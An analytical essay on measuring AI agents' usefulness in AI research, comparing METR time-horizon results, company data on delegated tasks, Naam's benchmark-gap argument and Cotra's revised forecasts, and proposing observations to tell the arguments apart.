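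An agent that fails at half of its longer tasks can still be worth a great deal to the people who use it, and counting only unaided success leaves out the help it gives before a person steps in. METR measured that help in a small randomised pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a language model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight. This is again a task with a timer, so the pilot can't show how much a better model helps with choosing what to work on. In a survey at OpenAI that posed a hypothetical trade-off, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents.

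At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. This gap doesn't match the divide between checkable and uncheckable work, because the software that runs models, including kernels, is fairly easy to time and test. Some failures may come from the difficulty of fitting new code into a large working system, as with the kernels that were fast in isolation but slowed a whole network. The coding tasks may also have been longer, or researchers may have kept the easy ones for themselves. The headline of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that agents "stumble on core software engineering", but the 25% covers only one kind of code.

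### A 33-fold gap

Naam (2026), a technology writer, quantifies the overshoot argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam estimated time horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models from their benchmark scores and compared them with horizons from the companies' own data on real use. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The horizons in the original *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research, were more than 110 times as long as those in either company's data. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, and that designers favour neat tasks for benchmarks because they need results that a program can mark.

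He estimates the horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, close to the 16 minutes calculated above. But at 50% success, the gap between METR's result and OpenAI's is only about 12-fold, so much of the 33-fold figure depends on the choice of an 80% success threshold.

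Naam responds to three objections, and each has some force. One is that Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores, which he converted into hours, may be the wrong measure. His conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, but METR's direct tests found about the same horizon at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. METR's new tasks are harder than its old ones, which could explain some of the difference. Still, part of the gap probably comes from the conversion rather than from a difference between tests and real work.

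Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in his comparison. He points out that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. But if delegated work improves at the pace in the table, Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months to close even a 12-fold gap. A lead that long is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work, where Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first.

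The remaining objection is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but researchers often ask for things that turn out not to work. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and *k* = 1 has an 80% horizon of two hours. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, whatever their length, the 50% horizon would fall only to 5.6 hours, but the 80% horizon would fall to 30 minutes. If 20% were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon. A small share of impossible tasks could therefore produce much of Naam's gap and stop the 80% horizon from growing, however good the agents became.

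His criticism is strongest against anyone who reads METR's horizons as the length of job that a company can give an agent without supervision, a reading METR itself warns against. The criticism is weaker as evidence about the pace of progress, because his measure is so sensitive to failures unrelated to task length.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have also underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

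She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR's November figure of 27 hours is very close to her first forecast and far below her second. The comparison isn't fair, because she was predicting results on tasks like those in METR's old set, which the best models had nearly exhausted, and the new set is harder. Still, her first forecast looked badly wrong in March and nearly right in November, which shows that a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on the choice of tasks.

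Other short-range forecasts missed by modest amounts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was then a little over two hours, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about half a year later. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January revision, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months also amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

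These errors all concern how fast models improve at checkable tasks, and they amount to months rather than decades. They leave open whether a 100-hour horizon would mean automated research. Cotra suggests one reason it might. A typical one-hour task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a project of many months usually consists of smaller jobs. Once agents can reliably do jobs of about 80 hours, some could plan and hand out the work while others did it. She thinks this probably won't work fully, because splitting up a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. Conversely, the thousands of independent attempts in a kernel search can use years of computing time, but METR wouldn't count them as one long task, since they could all run at once.

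### Where forecasters stand

The AI Futures Project puts considerable weight on checkable tasks. It describes METR's tasks as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The benchmark could be the best available and still overstate what models do at work.

*AI 2027* has done badly on time horizons but well on the pace of research. By Naam's count, its time horizons are more than 100 times those inside OpenAI and Google. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Both could be right, because a company can speed up its research considerably with agents that need frequent help, provided its staff know when to give it. In that case, the length of task that agents finish alone is a poor guide to the speed of research, and *AI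 2027* may have been partly right for the wrong reason. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high, and most of the key evidence for it is secret.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, he welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

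Even if models become capable of research, organisations may be slow to use them, though such delays are less likely in AI companies than in hospitals or courts. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September, although part of the rise may come from a switch to more expensive models. The agents' judgement or the supply of chips is more likely to hold these companies back than reluctance to use agents. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than its figures for code and experiments suggest.

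### The 2024 kernel result as a predictor

In late 2024, two general models beat all nine experts on the kernel problem in RE-Bench. Someone who took this as an early sign of progress in other kinds of work could now compare it with the later results described earlier.

| Kind of work | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels, against a contest's best human entry | January 2026 | 15% less running time |
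| Software tasks | February 2026 | Horizon of about 12 hours |
| Research papers without a checker | July 2026 | Reviewers rejected both |
| Open problems in mathematics | October 2026 | Progress on 372 problems |
| A new training method | October 2026 | 15% of a human method's gain |
| Kernels, against FlashAttention-3 and -4 | November 2026 | 1.16 and 1.46 times as fast |
| Designing AI evaluations | November 2026 | Borderline |

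Early results were a good predictor of later progress in work that can be checked. Within two years, models went from one kernel problem to some of the best-tuned kernels in use, and to mathematics that specialists had missed for decades. In research that depends on choosing a direction and judging one's own results, models became competent at engineering over two years but had no comparable success. The attempt to invent a training method falls in between, because its results could be scored, but only slowly and with noise.

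This record gives some support to both arguments, but the case for the early-sign reading has a weakness. General models improved at almost everything in those two years, so nearly any strong result from 2024 would now look like an early sign. The RE-Bench result is stronger evidence only if it predicted later progress better than the general trend did, and nobody seems to have tested that. AlphaTensor is also a reason for caution, because it could play only one game and its success was no guide to when AI would do research. The kernel result was more informative because it came from general models.

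The 2024 result could also have misled people at the time about timing. The agents relied on a checker to pick out their few good attempts, which is also possible in mathematics and software. It is seldom possible in a research programme, so the lag there could easily be longer than two years, and the 2024 result doesn't show how much longer.

### What would favour each argument

A further kernel record would tell forecasters little, since both arguments predict one. Four other observations would separate them better.

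| Observation | Favours an early sign if | Favours overshoot if |
|---|---|---|
| New models on a fixed sample of tasks that researchers delegated in 2026 | Horizons double about as fast as on METR's tasks | Horizons grow much more slowly |
| Success on short delegated tasks, without the impossible ones | The 80% horizon grows along with the 50% horizon | It stays at a few minutes |
| Papers and evaluation designs that experts judge without knowing who wrote them | Experts accept a growing share | Experts still reject nearly all of them when METR's horizon passes a month |
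| Pace of progress at a company whose computing power stays the same | It keeps rising | It falls back once the checkable work is done |

OpenAI could make the first of these observations fairly easily. It has records of what its researchers asked for, so it could set aside a few hundred requests from 2026, have people confirm that each one is possible, and give them to every later model. The results would then not depend on changes in what researchers delegate, which either side can currently use to explain away any future change in the percentages. The requests would have to stay out of the models' training data, and someone would still have to judge the results that no program can mark.
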